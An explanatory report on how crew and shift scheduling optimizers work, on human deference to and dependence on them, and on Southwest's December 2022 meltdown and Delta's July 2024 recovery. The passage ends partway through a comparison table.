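# What airline and workforce scheduling meltdowns show about humans deferring to optimization software

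## How scheduling software works and what deferring to it means

Airlines, hospitals and retail chains use optimization software to decide who works where and when. The software searches possible schedules for the cheapest one that breaks no rules. People then check the result, correct it, or use it unchanged. In December 2022, Southwest Airlines lost control of its crew schedule and cancelled thousands of flights over the Christmas holidays. One possible explanation for such a collapse is that staff trusted the software's answers too much. Another is that they could not run the airline without it, whatever they thought of its answers. These explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires some understanding of what the software computes.

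The program that searches for a schedule is called an optimizer, or solver. Its designers give it an objective, the quantity to minimize, such as crew cost or labor hours. They also give it constraints, the rules that every acceptable schedule must satisfy, such as a legal limit on duty hours.

### From timetable to roster

Airlines usually plan their schedules in stages, which Wen, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe in *Airline Crew Scheduling*. Planners first decide which routes to fly and how often. They then assign an aircraft type to each flight, and route the individual aircraft so that each gets its maintenance on time. They assign crews last, although crews are an airline's second-largest operating cost after fuel.

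Crew scheduling has two steps. The first builds pairings, which are sequences of flights that start and end at a crew's home base and that one crew works from beginning to end, typically over two to five days. The second step, rostering, then assigns pairings to individuals, usually four or five each for a month. These assignments must respect each person's qualifications, rest and, to some extent, wishes.

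Many rules decide whether a pairing is legal. *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) groups them by kind. Each flight must leave from the airport where the previous one landed. Breaks between flights and overnight rests have minimum and maximum lengths. A day's duty is limited in both flights and hours. The cost of a pairing includes hotels, meals, pay for flying, and pay for guaranteed hours that the crew does not fly. Sometimes crew members must travel as passengers to reach the airport where their next flight starts, which is called deadheading. Airlines dislike it because they pay the crew members' wages and can't sell the seats they occupy.

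Splitting the work into stages keeps each stage small enough to solve, but the resulting schedule can cost more than one planned as a whole. Crew planners work with aircraft routes that are already fixed, and those routes partly determine which pairings are possible, because a crew that changes aircraft needs time to cross the airport. *Aircraft routing and crew pairing* (Parmentier and Meunier, 2017), a project with Air France, cites two earlier estimates of what airlines could save by solving both problems together, one of 5% on average and the other of 1.6%.

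### Choosing the pairings

Suppose somebody has listed every legal pairing and its cost. What remains is to pick from the list, and the standard way to write that choice down is the set-partitioning model:

```
minimize     Σ c(p) · x(p)           summed over all pairings p
subject to   Σ a(p,f) · x(p) = 1     for every flight f
             x(p) = 0 or 1           for every pairing p
```

Here c(p) is the cost of pairing p. The variable x(p) equals 1 if the airline uses pairing p and 0 otherwise, and a(p,f) equals 1 if pairing p contains flight f and 0 otherwise. The problem is to find the cheapest set of pairings that covers each flight exactly once. Some airlines relax "exactly once" to "at least once", which turns the model into a set-covering problem. Any extra crew on a flight then ride as passengers.

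A small example shows how the parts affect each other. Flights A and D leave the crews' home base for the same outlying city. Flight C returns in the afternoon and flight B in the evening. Each crew goes out on one flight and home on another, so there are four legal pairings.

| Pairing | What the crew does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AB | Out on A, home on B | 5 |
| CD | Out on D, home on C | 5 |
| AC | Out on A, home on C | 4 |
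| BD | Out on D, home on B | 7 |

Choosing AB rules out AC and BD, because flight A or flight B would then have two crews. That leaves CD for the other two flights. Choosing AC forces BD in the same way. So there are only two complete schedules, AB with CD at a cost of 10 and AC with BD at a cost of 11, and the optimizer returns the first. AC is the cheapest pairing on the list, but it is not in the best schedule because choosing it leaves flights B and D, which cost 7 to cover.

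Now suppose D runs late and its crew can no longer connect to C. CD becomes illegal, and the only cover left is AC with BD, at 11. The crew on flight A now has to come home on a different flight, even though its original pairing was still legal.

With four flights, anyone can check the answer by hand, but the number of legal pairings grows quickly as flights are added. Aggarwal and colleagues mention a case with 250 flights and more than five million legal pairings. Their own test network, from a US airline with over 4,200 flights and 15 crew bases, has more than a billion, and the solver must choose a combination of them. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with its size. *A Partial Duty Formulation for Crew Scheduling* (2026) proves a strong form of NP-hardness for a version with limits on duty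 length and rules about breaks.

Solvers can still handle problems that are hard in this sense. Nobody can write out a billion pairings, so most large solvers use column generation, which starts from a short list and adds only pairings that might improve the plan. The solver first finds the best plan from the short list, in a simplified version of the problem that allows fractions of a pairing. That calculation also gives each flight a price, which is roughly what it costs the current plan to cover that flight. A second routine then looks for a pairing that costs less than the combined prices of its flights and adds it to the list. The solver repeats these steps until no such pairing exists.

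If the solver in the example starts with only AC and BD, its plan costs 11 and the four prices sum to 11. AB and CD cover the same flights for 10, so at least one of them must be a bargain at those prices. Once the solver adds it to the list, the new prices make the other a bargain too, and the solver finds the schedule costing 10. A last step turns any fractions into whole pairings. Parmentier and Meunier used a refined version of this method to solve Air France's largest crew pairing problems to proven optimality within minutes. Researchers are now adding machine learning to the method. *Beyond Decoupled Decisions* (2026) trains a policy to choose which newly found pairings to add to the list, and tests it on stretches of real airline schedules containing up to 1,013 flights.

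### Planning ahead and repairing on the day

Planners do all of this weeks or months before departure, when they can run the solver overnight and try again in the morning. Recovery means repairing aircraft, crew and passenger plans after a disruption breaks the schedule. It has the same kinds of constraints but much less freedom, because crews are partway through their pairings and have already used some of their legal hours, and some are in the wrong city.

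A new schedule also has to reach crews in time. When D runs late in the example, the switch to AC with BD works only if the crew that came in on A hears about it before C is due to leave. After that, the new schedule is a stale solution, one that satisfied every rule when the solver produced it but no longer fits the facts. Planners can partly allow for this by building in slack (spare crews, aircraft or time). But slack costs money every day, and a model that minimizes only planned cost will remove it unless someone writes its value into the objective or the constraints.

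Airlines usually repair the aircraft plan first, then the crews, then the passengers' bookings. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, 2025) reports that controllers in an airline's control center rely heavily on manual adjustments and experience, with limited help from software. Under time pressure, they tend to take the first workable plan they find. According to the paper, it is virtually impossible for them to assess the full impact of a disruption by hand. Its lead authors work for a company that has its own recovery system to promote, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the number of possible crew pairings also supports it.

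Repairing the aircraft schedule before the crew schedule also creates work. If a controller swaps in an aircraft of another type, the crew may not be licensed to fly it, and then crews have to swap too (*Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search*, 2025). *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (Airways Magazine, 2026) describes what happens when an aircraft is late. Crew control checks whether the proposed crew may work the revised flight, dispatchers recheck the flight plan for the replacement aircraft, and ground staff need the new details. If conditions change during these checks, the teams have to start again, and they all need compatible versions of the plan. Software that repairs aircraft and crew plans together exists, but control centers have been slow to adopt it.

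### Shifts in hospitals and shops

An airline knows what work it has to staff because it publishes its own timetable, but a hospital ward or a shop has to estimate it. Software for a ward or shop therefore forecasts demand first, then converts the forecast into the number of staff required in each hour or shift, and then assigns people.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that converts expected demand for care into the number of nurses needed. It forecasts the minutes of care a ward's patients will need in each of the next 720 hours, totals them for each early, late and night shift, and divides each total by 480, the minutes of care one nurse can give in an eight-hour shift. A late shift with 4,800 minutes of expected care therefore needs ten nurses. A shop would forecast customers or sales instead,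 and divide by the number one employee can handle.

Staffing calculations divide expected demand by the capacity of each employee, which depends on a judgment about how hard people can work. *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Passenger Assistance Demand for Rail Station Workforce Planning* (2026) sets a station employee's hourly capacity at A × (1 − M), where A is the greatest number of passengers that one fully available person can safely assist and M is a margin for training, uncertainty and disruption. If A is four and M is a quarter, the planner assumes that each employee can assist three passengers an hour. Someone has to choose M, and that choice affects every roster based on it.

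Fitting shifts to an hourly curve is complicated because people work several hours at a time. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) models intensive-care staffing with nurses who each work L hours and need τ hours' notice. The staff present at hour t are those who started between hours t − L + 1 and t, in response to requests that managers made τ hours before each start. If nurses need a day's notice, a manager who sees a shortage at noon cannot bring in more staff through the normal process until noon the next day.

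Once staffing numbers are set, the software assigns individual people to shifts. *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty* (Zhang, Tang and Lau, 2025) models a surgical ward in Singapore using hard and soft rules. The hard rules, which allow no exceptions, include that a nurse works at most one shift a day, never works a morning shift straight after a night shift, and stays within contracted hours. The optimizer can break soft rules, but doing so adds a penalty to its objective. Covering patients' forecast needs and granting a nurse's request for a particular day off are both soft rules in this model.

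Scheduling failures are easier to notice in aviation than in hospitals or shops. A flight can't leave without a legal crew, so a broken crew schedule shows up on the departure board. An understaffed ward or shop stays open, and people can mistake the failure for an ordinary bad day. The solver may also be working correctly, because a schedule can be exactly optimal for a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

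### Why users cannot see the reasons

Scheduling software is opaque to the person who receives the schedule because that person does not see the model. The set-partitioning model itself takes only three lines, and every rule and cost in it is explicit, unlike in a neural network. But there are many rules. Parmentier and Meunier report that Air France's collective agreements run to hundreds of pages, and a pairing has to comply with all of them. A dispatcher may know most of these rules without being able to say which of them shaped tonight's plan. The plan also does not show its inputs, so if the record of where a crew is is wrong, the optimizer will produce a schedule that looks as orderly as a correct one.

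Even a user who knew the rules perfectly would have difficulty explaining a single assignment. In the example, the crew that flies out on A waits for the evening flight home at a cost of 5, although the afternoon flight would cost only 4. It waits because otherwise the other crew would have to take the evening flight, at a cost of 7. A user could not see this from the first crew's pairing alone. In a real network the reason may be several such steps away, at another base.

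*EXALT* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining optimization results, notes that users question proposed answers and look for alternatives even in problems as simple as finding the shortest route. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) says that research on explaining automated decisions has focused on machine learning much more than on optimizers. It presents a method for handling questions of the form "why this and not that?" The method adds the user's alternative to the problem as a constraint, requires a better result than the existing solution, and extracts a smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold together. A language model then puts that set into sentences. For the crew on A, the conflict would be between the cover rules for flights B and D and the requirement to beat a total of 10. Lera-Leri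 and colleagues tested the method on project schedules and university degree plans. Scheduling airline crews would be a much larger problem.

Explanations may not improve people's judgment. Rollwagen and colleagues gave 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their deputies, six suggested shift changes with short reasons attached ("reduction of overstaffing") and six without. On average, the participants accepted 4.50 of the suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of those without. Eye tracking showed that when reasons were on the screen, participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions (about 24% against 19%) and a smaller share looking at the shift plan itself (about 65% against 73%). The sample is small, and people who look at the plan less don't necessarily check it less well, but explanations do seem to replace some of the time spent looking at the schedule.

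### Deference and dependence

Deference here means accepting the software's answer without an independent check, or against one's own judgment. Dependence means being unable to do the task at the required scale or speed without the software, whether or not one trusts it. People often call both "overreliance", but either can occur without the other. A shop manager who approves whatever rota the system proposes, but could write one on paper, defers without being dependent. An airline crew scheduler who distrusts the system and disputes its answers all day still depends on it, because they could not build ten thousand assignments by hand.

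An incident shows deference if a person accepted a poor recommendation despite having the information and time to see that it was poor. It shows dependence if the work stopped or fell behind when the software did. Better checking, training or authority to refuse may reduce deference. Dependence calls for more reliable software or a manual fallback, meaning the procedures, staff and records that let people carry on when the software fails.

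A controller who has four minutes to decide and cannot work out an alternative by hand may accept a doubtful plan from the software because no other plan exists. This is a borderline case of deference, since the controller accepts the plan out of dependence on the software, and telling the controller to be more skeptical would not help much.

Automation bias is a narrower idea, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, gives the definition by Mosier and colleagues that much of the literature uses, in which people substitute automated cues for looking carefully themselves. It distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong instruction. The EU's AI Act requires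 providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Participants tended to follow the computer, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to warn them, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working with no alerts at all.

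### What an override rate leaves out

An override is a person's change to, or rejection of, what the software proposed. Companies can count overrides easily, but the count doesn't measure judgment, because there are four possible cases: a person can follow good advice, follow bad advice, reject good advice, or reject bad advice. A low count may therefore reflect good advice rather than rubber-stamping, and a high count may include good advice that people rejected without thinking.

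Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured all four. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI system designed to be right in exactly 75% of cases. The decisions divided as follows, in percent of all trials, averaged over all versions of the task.

| | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 54.2 | 20.8 |
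| Bad advice | 15.3 | 9.7 |

The participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. They were right 63.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

Nobody could have learned this from the override rate alone. At the same 30.5% rate, scores could have ranged from 44.5%, if every override had rejected good advice, to 94.5%, if the overrides had rejected all the bad advice and only a little of the good. Rejecting advice at random at that rate would have given about 60%, so the participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much.

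More agreement with a system doesn't show that people are judging its advice better, either. When Mishra and colleagues also showed what the system had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, people followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but caught wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%).

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the system's recommendation when their own judgment differs from it. It calculates separately how much a person loses by following too often or too seldom, and how much by following in the wrong cases. Someone can have exactly the right reliance level and still lose a great deal by following in the wrong cases.

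Applying this to schedules takes some care, because car prices had a correct answer that three experts had settled beforehand, and there were only two options, so rejecting bad advice was enough to be right. A dispatcher who rejects a bad crew plan still has to produce a better one, possibly in minutes. Scheduling systems also do not normally record what the user would have done unaided, so an accepted plan might reflect agreement, inattention or the lack of any alternative. To find out which, a researcher has to know how good the accepted and rejected plans were, or plant a poor recommendation and see how people respond.

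## Southwest, December 2022: how the crew schedule collapsed

Southwest's crew schedule collapsed in the week of Christmas 2022, after Winter Storm Elliott stopped most of the airline's flying at two of its largest bases. The two fullest accounts are testimony to a US Senate committee on February 9, 2023. *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (Murray, 2023) is from the president of the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association, the pilots' union, and *Testimony of Andrew Watterson* (Watterson, 2023) is from the airline's chief operating officer. Both witnesses had an interest in who was blamed, but they agree on most of the sequence. Neither gave the committee a record of which software proposals the schedulers accepted or rejected, so any judgment about how far the schedulers trusted the software has to rest on the order of events.

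### Two tools for one schedule

Southwest used two programs to repair its schedule during a disruption. Dispatch staff at the airline's control center in Dallas used Baker, which re-plans aircraft and passengers when flights are late or cancelled. Crew schedulers used SkySolver, the employees' name for Crew Optimization, a General Electric (GE) product that several airlines use. Southwest had customized its copy, which was nearing the end of its life, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022).

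A group of dispatch supervisors built Baker with software developers and named it after a late colleague, Mike Baker, according to Deloitte's *Southwest Airlines Baker Group*. Before Baker, supervisors could spend hours working out a single solution, and they made many decisions on instinct, which the group came to believe often led to worse results. With Baker, supervisors still made the decisions, but they could see the likely consequences first. By the end of 2016, passengers were learning of cancellations up to ten hours ahead instead of two hours or less, and the number of customers delayed by two hours or more had fallen by 95% in two years.

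Accounts differ on how far Baker considered crews. FICO, whose optimization software Baker uses, listed fewer crew changes on disrupted days among the tool's benefits. Murray testified that Baker has minimal crew programming and does not effectively account for crew requirements. Both could be true, because a tool can reduce crew changes on average without checking that each flight in its plan has a rested crew that can legally fly it. *RecovAir* (Peng and Li, 2025), a peer-reviewed simulation study, also describes Baker and SkySolver as producing contradictory plans, but it relies on Murray's testimony for this and so is not independent evidence.

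SkySolver split the problem further by scheduling pilots and flight attendants separately, although a flight needs both. Baker might keep a flight because its aircraft was in place, and SkySolver might find pilots for it but no flight attendants. The flight then couldn't leave, and its pilots and aircraft wouldn't be where they were due next.

Another limit of SkySolver did more damage. It could assign crews only to future flights. Lauren Woods, Southwest's chief information officer, told Fortune (2023) that the airline's automated systems failed on itineraries whose scheduled times had already passed. Suppose dispatchers cancel a crew's two o'clock flight from Denver to Phoenix a few minutes before departure. The crew's schedule still has them flying to Phoenix and working another flight from there. By the time a scheduler gets to the problem, two o'clock has passed, so SkySolver can't repair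 the schedule and somebody has to correct it by hand. Until then, the solver can't give the crew new work, and the flight from Phoenix has no crew.

### From December 20 to December 26

Southwest had cancelled only about 70 of 26,000 flights over Thanksgiving, executives told The Wall Street Journal. On Tuesday, December 20, managers told the pilots' union at a regular meeting that Chicago Midway airport might close completely and that Denver would lose some flights. According to Murray, the managers believed they had ample time to process the cancellations, and they put no extra crew schedulers on reserve. In a large storm, the airline usually cancelled flights in batches, well before departure.

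The storm reached Denver on Wednesday night, with heavy snow, quarter-mile visibility and a temperature of −8°F (−22°C). Watterson testified that conditions were worse than forecast, and that the cold affected the hydraulics of the jet bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles. Southwest cancelled almost its entire Denver schedule from that evening until Friday morning, and almost its entire Midway schedule from midday on Thursday through Friday. The two airports are Southwest's largest stations and two of its eleven crew bases, and a quarter of its flight crews start and finish work there. Southwest crews generally work three-day pairings, so a crew that could not leave Denver on the first day was missing from other cities on the second and third, whatever the weather there.

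On Thursday, December 22, last-minute cancellations began to climb. Schedulers had already built plans for the next day that accounted for late flights, duty limits and rest, and the new cancellations forced them to start again. Watterson blames poor communication between the control center, the stations and the crew schedulers. Southwest cancelled flights in frequent small waves close to departure rather than in batches, and each wave required more changes to crew schedules.

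By Friday, Baker's recovery plan no longer matched the available crews, according to Murray. A vice president sent a memo blaming sick calls, fatigue and too little overtime flying. The airline had been saving money by using its reserve pilots before paying volunteers for overtime, and it now reversed that order. Murray thinks the change came too late, but concedes that it might not have mattered by then.

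Watterson says the weather problem became a crew scheduling problem on Saturday, December 24. Bob Jordan, the chief executive, also says in the AviationPros interview *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan Talks about the Holiday Meltdown* that Southwest began to diverge from the rest of the industry that day. That weekend, Crew Scheduling told dispatchers it could not handle any more inquiries.

Schedulers could find out where crews were from their records, which were wrong, or by telephone, but the lines were full. Before the storm, Jordan had said that someone had to call reassigned crews or "chase them down in the airport" (Fortune, 2022). He told Cranky Flier's *We Really Messed Up Here* that Southwest did have automatic notification, but he believed that requiring crews to acknowledge it would take a change to their union contracts. During the collapse, some crew members posted screenshots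 showing they had been on hold for eight hours or more. *The story behind Southwest's terrible, horrible, no-good, very bad week* (Bove, 2022) reports that the flight attendants' union put the waits at three to fifteen hours. Crew members who couldn't get through could neither receive an assignment nor report where they were, so the records became less accurate as the queue grew.

Hotels were another bottleneck. The team that books crew rooms could not keep up with so many last-minute changes, and stranded crews had to compete with stranded passengers for rooms. Crews without rooms could not get the rest they needed before their next duty, so more flights had no crew the next day.

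Several times, the airline's leaders thought they had the problem under control. Jordan recalled having "a good plan" on the night of the 24th and another on the night of the 25th. On Sunday afternoon, Watterson thought the worst might be over. But aircraft waiting for crews were occupying gates that arriving flights needed, and several key airports were close to gridlock. According to The Wall Street Journal, Southwest cancelled more flights to prevent gridlock, which broke more of the crew plans. On Monday morning, December 26, managers found the airline in worse shape than they had expected. They decided to cancel about two-thirds of all flights from the 27th to the 29th to get crews and aircraft back into position. That night, Watterson wrote to employees that aircraft were available but the airline's technology could not match crews to them.

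Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the event from public flight data in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*. They report that cancellations rose from under 5% of flights to over 50% between December 21 and 24, then to as much as 77% once Southwest was cancelling flights in advance to reset the network. Their model also suggests how cities with good weather lost flights. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them passed through Denver or Midway first. From the model, they inferred a growing shortage of aircraft at Las Vegas, Phoenix and Dallas. The model does not include crews, so flights cancelled for lack of crew may appear in the results as aircraft shortages.

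### How a plan goes stale

An example with invented numbers, not Southwest's, shows how outdated solutions can overwhelm a recovery. Suppose that 200 crew members need new assignments, and that computing and communicating the assignments takes 60 minutes. Suppose also that in every minute each assignment has the same probability *q* of becoming impossible, perhaps because dispatchers cancel one of its flights or the crew member runs out of legal hours. The share of assignments still valid after an hour is then (1 − *q*)⁶⁰.

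| Chance of failure per minute | Still valid after 60 minutes | Out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 55% | 109 |
| 3% | about 16% | 32 |

The assignments that fail go back into the queue, along with any the storm has broken in the meantime. If the storm breaks another 100 assignments every hour, then at a failure rate of 1% a minute the schedulers repair 109 and the backlog shrinks by nine an hour. At 3% they repair only 32 and the backlog grows by 68 an hour, although they are working just as hard and the solver's answers are just as good. The backlog holds steady at about 1.15% a minute. Near that rate, slightly worse conditions can turn a slow recovery into a growing backlog. This may partly explain why Southwest's managers believed more than once that they were recovering.

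One remedy is to make the process faster. At a failure rate of 3%, cutting it from 60 minutes to 20 would leave 54% of the assignments valid, nearly as many as an hour-long process at 1%. Peng and Li report that most airline schedulers expect a recovery model to produce good fleet-wide solutions in one to two minutes, and that most published algorithms are slower than that even on test cases with fewer than 100 aircraft. But a faster solver shortens only the computation. If 50 of the 60 minutes are spent on telephone calls, an instant solver would raise the share of valid assignments from 16% to just 22%. An airline can instead lower the failure rate by cancelling many flights well in advance, as Southwest finally did on the 26th.

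In the illustration, failures are independent, but real ones come in clusters because cancelling a flight voids its crew's assignments on that flight and often on later ones.

At Southwest, both the crew solver's answers and its inputs became outdated. Peng and Li, again drawing on the union's testimony, write that the solver could not produce workable solutions before its inputs changed. The evidence that the inputs were outdated is stronger because it also comes from the airline. Watterson testified that schedulers fell behind in updating individual crew assignments, and that without updated schedules the software could not reassign crews to flights that needed them.

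### Who supplied the numbers

Many of the figures people quote about the collapse come from the pilots' union. The main checks on them are Southwest's statements and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023), which penalized the airline for how it treated passengers.

| | Pilots' union | Southwest | Transportation Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 16,700 cancelled | No total in its testimony or final summary | Over 16,900 "cancelled or significantly delayed" |
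| Passengers | About 2 million | Nearly 2 million | Over 2 million |
| Empty flights to move aircraft and crews | 517 | Confirms them, gives no number | Not covered |
| Pilots deadheading each day | 1,000 to 2,500 | No number | Not covered |
| Pilots on duty for more than 15 hours | Over 1,000 | No number | Not covered |

The flight and passenger counts are well supported. The department's total of 16,900 flights is slightly higher than the union's 16,700, but it includes long delays and covers December 21 to January 2. The department's press release, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), describes all 16,900 flights as cancelled, which contradicts its order. The union's figure is safer for cancellations, and the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee also used it in *Cantwell Statement Ahead of Southwest Hearing*.

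The figures for empty flights, deadheading and long duty days come only from the union, but they are plausible. The union represents about 10,200 pilots, so its deadheading figure means that between a tenth and a quarter of them traveled as passengers on any given day. In its final summary of the event, Southwest Airlines (2023) confirms that it ferried aircraft to get crews and planes back into place. Some of this movement was needed to rebuild the schedule, but Murray's count of more than 10,000 "inefficient" deadhead flights doesn't separate those flights from the ones that resulted from bad assignments. The deadheading figures do support Murray's argument that the airline had enough pilots, and Southwest's summary also describes the airline as fully staffed.

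### The dispute over cause

The union blames years of neglect. Murray testified that the union had warned Southwest since 2014 that its crew scheduling technology and processes were failing, and that the airline had averaged one major operational failure every 18 months since 2011. On a November 7, 2022 podcast, Murray said Southwest was one thunderstorm or one router failure away from a complete meltdown. The flight attendants' union told Bove that unions had been asking for modern equipment since at least 2015.

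The closest precedent is the failure of October 2021, when thunderstorms and air traffic restrictions in Florida disrupted Southwest's network for several days. The union counts over 2,200 cancellations and Bove over 1,800. The disruption cost $75 million. As in December 2022, some crews had no hotel rooms and came close to their limits on working hours. The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023) reports that Southwest was acutely short of crews in October 2021, and that it spent 2022 exploring better software but moved too slowly. The schedule collapsed in December 2022 even though Southwest was not short of crews, which suggests that the weakness was more in matching crews to flights than in the number of crews.

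Southwest's own management confirmed part of the union's account. On December 27, Brendan Conlon, the vice president of crew scheduling, told employees in a message quoted by The Air Current that the company had been "long aware of the limitations of our current tools". There are still reasons to discount the union's account, since its contract with the airline was unsettled and its yearly predictions of a collapse were bound to come true eventually.

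Jordan gives a different order of events. In Axios' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan on rebuilding reputation* (2023), the chief executive said that a weather event became a crew and aircraft routing event, which then pushed the technology past the point where it could help. "It wasn't a technology event," Jordan said. Reuters' *Southwest CEO Jordan finds himself in eye of storm* reports that Jordan told an earnings call the technology had "worked as designed". The company's final summary lists three root causes: too little winter equipment, waves of last-minute cancellations that forced staff into slow manual work, and poor communication between teams. The summary does not list software as a cause, but staff had to work by hand because the software could not clear a backlog of broken schedules, and the same document describes an upgrade meant to fix this.

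Much of this disagreement is about the word "cause". Jordan is right that the storm came first and that SkySolver did what GE had built it to do, but the union is also right that Southwest needed a function it didn't have. Comparing Southwest with other airlines in the same storm is a better test. Fortune (2022) reported that Delta, American and United had largely returned to normal by December 28, when Southwest was still cancelling more than 60% of its flights. So the storm alone does not explain a collapse that lasted until the 30th.

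The airlines did not all face the same conditions, though. Cranky Flier points out that the wind in Chicago blew across Midway's runways much more than across O'Hare's, where United has its hub. Southwest also had a quarter of its crews based at the two stations the storm hit first. Its aircraft generally fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub, and a consultant told The Wall Street Journal that this makes problems harder to contain. Jordan and Murray both deny that the network was to blame.

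According to Murray, other airlines used the same GE crew optimizer during the storm without trouble. Southwest has confirmed that its supplier provides crew software to many airlines, but has not said how they fared. If Murray is right, a defective solver cannot be the whole explanation, and Murray blames Southwest's outdated scheduling practices and patchwork of systems. The software may still have contributed, since a Southwest spokesperson told Cranky Flier that the update for past problems "wasn't previously available", and Southwest later described it as helping other airlines too. Those airlines probably had the same gap in their software but never had a large enough backlog for it to matter.

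No public authority has settled the question. The U.S. Department of Transportation investigated whether Southwest had scheduled flights unrealistically but closed the investigation without a finding either way, and its order contains no finding about crew software. Southwest commissioned an outside review from Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm where Watterson had worked for a dozen years.

### Misplaced trust or dependence

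The dispatchers' use of Baker is the strongest candidate for deference. They had good reason to trust the tool, because it had worked well in earlier storms and their experience with it had made them wary of their own instincts. If Murray's description is accurate, they were also working from aircraft plans that took little account of crews. But deference, in the sense used here, requires that a person could have checked the answer. By the weekend, Crew Scheduling had no reliable crew information to give the dispatchers, so a dispatcher who doubted Baker's plan could not have found out which of its flights had crews.

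Whether the schedulers deferred to SkySolver is harder to judge. The pilots' union had complained for years that the program sent crews on roundabout journeys. Murray told The Wall Street Journal that during the storm it assigned one pilot to fly as a passenger from Baltimore to Manchester, New Hampshire, and back the next day, without working a flight. Another pilot spent five days flying only as a passenger and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from base. A scheduler who approved either assignment after checking it properly may have been deferring to the software. But an odd assignment may be part of the best overall schedule, and plans that were sensible at first may have become absurd as flights were cancelled. In the five-day case, it is unclear whether SkySolver or an overworked scheduler made the assignments.

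There is also no exact time at which the schedulers stopped relying on SkySolver. They were already tracking crews by hand over the weekend of December 24 and 25. They turned to manual work because SkySolver could not deal with flights in the past, and neither side's account suggests that they did so because they had stopped believing its answers. They did the manual work partly to correct the records so that they could use the program again. Southwest trained more than 100 employees from other departments to help, according to Cranky Flier.

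This is strong evidence that Southwest depended on its scheduling software. Once the schedulers had to work by hand, they fell behind and could not catch up while the airline kept flying. "There just was not enough time in the day," Watterson told The Wall Street Journal. The software ran throughout but couldn't use the data it had, so an airline can suffer from depending on a program even without an outage. Schedulers who were more skeptical of the software would have faced the same backlog.

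Some of the airline's leaders did trust their systems too much. Fortune reported that before the storm, Jordan said Southwest had "outrun" its tools, but at the same event Watterson called its scheduling system "the best in the world". During the storm, Jordan expected the airline's usual approach to work, which was to keep operating and let the schedule settle after three or four days. This trust affected how the airline prepared and how long it waited before cancelling flights on a large scale, but it didn't involve accepting a particular answer from a solver. If its leaders had expected the crew software to fail in a big enough storm, they could have trained those 100 employees before December 20.

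## Delta, July 2024: a shared outage and one slow recovery

Early on Friday, July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide and stopped flights at several large US airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Because the airlines' disruptions had the same cause, their recoveries are easier to compare than those after the 2022 storm, which hit Southwest's bases especially hard.

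Delta, United and American all halted departures that morning. American was close to normal the next day, and United by Monday. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's lawyer, David Boies, said more than 1.3 million customers were affected. Delta estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue and spent another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews.

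### Cancellations by airline and day

Delta cancelled about 1,500 flights on Friday, more than a third of its schedule, according to CNN (2024). American cancelled almost 9% of its flights that day but just over 1% on Saturday, according to data from the analytics company Cirium, reported in The Dallas Morning News' *Delta still struggling after CrowdStrike outage while American Airlines back on track* (2024). Delta was still cancelling around 1,500 flights a day over the weekend, about a quarter of its schedule, according to OAG's *CrowdStrike Travel Chaos* (2024).

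Delta cancelled 1,160 flights on Monday, while United, American and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200 (Webster, *Southwest’s crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta*, 2024). On Tuesday, Delta cancelled more than 480, not counting its regional partners (Travel Weekly, *Delta's operational troubles extend into a fifth day after CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). It cancelled about 50 on Wednesday and none on Thursday morning, according to its own log, *July 2024 operation* (2024).

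The three-day totals in the table below come from Travel Weekly's *Delta hasn't recovered from the CrowdStrike tech outage* (2024), and the monthly figures come from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2024). Delta's three-day total includes flights by regional partners, but the monthly figures count only domestic flights that each airline operated itself.

| | Cancelled, July 19–21 | Monday, July 22 | Cancelled in all of July |
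|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 4,675 | 1,160 cancelled | 6,053 (6.6%) |
| United | 1,706 | Restored | 2,452 (3.7%) |
| American | 860 | Mostly normal | 2,208 (2.5%) |
| Spirit | 550 | Normal | 1,278 (5.2%) |
| Southwest | Few | Under 1% cancelled | 849 (0.7%) |

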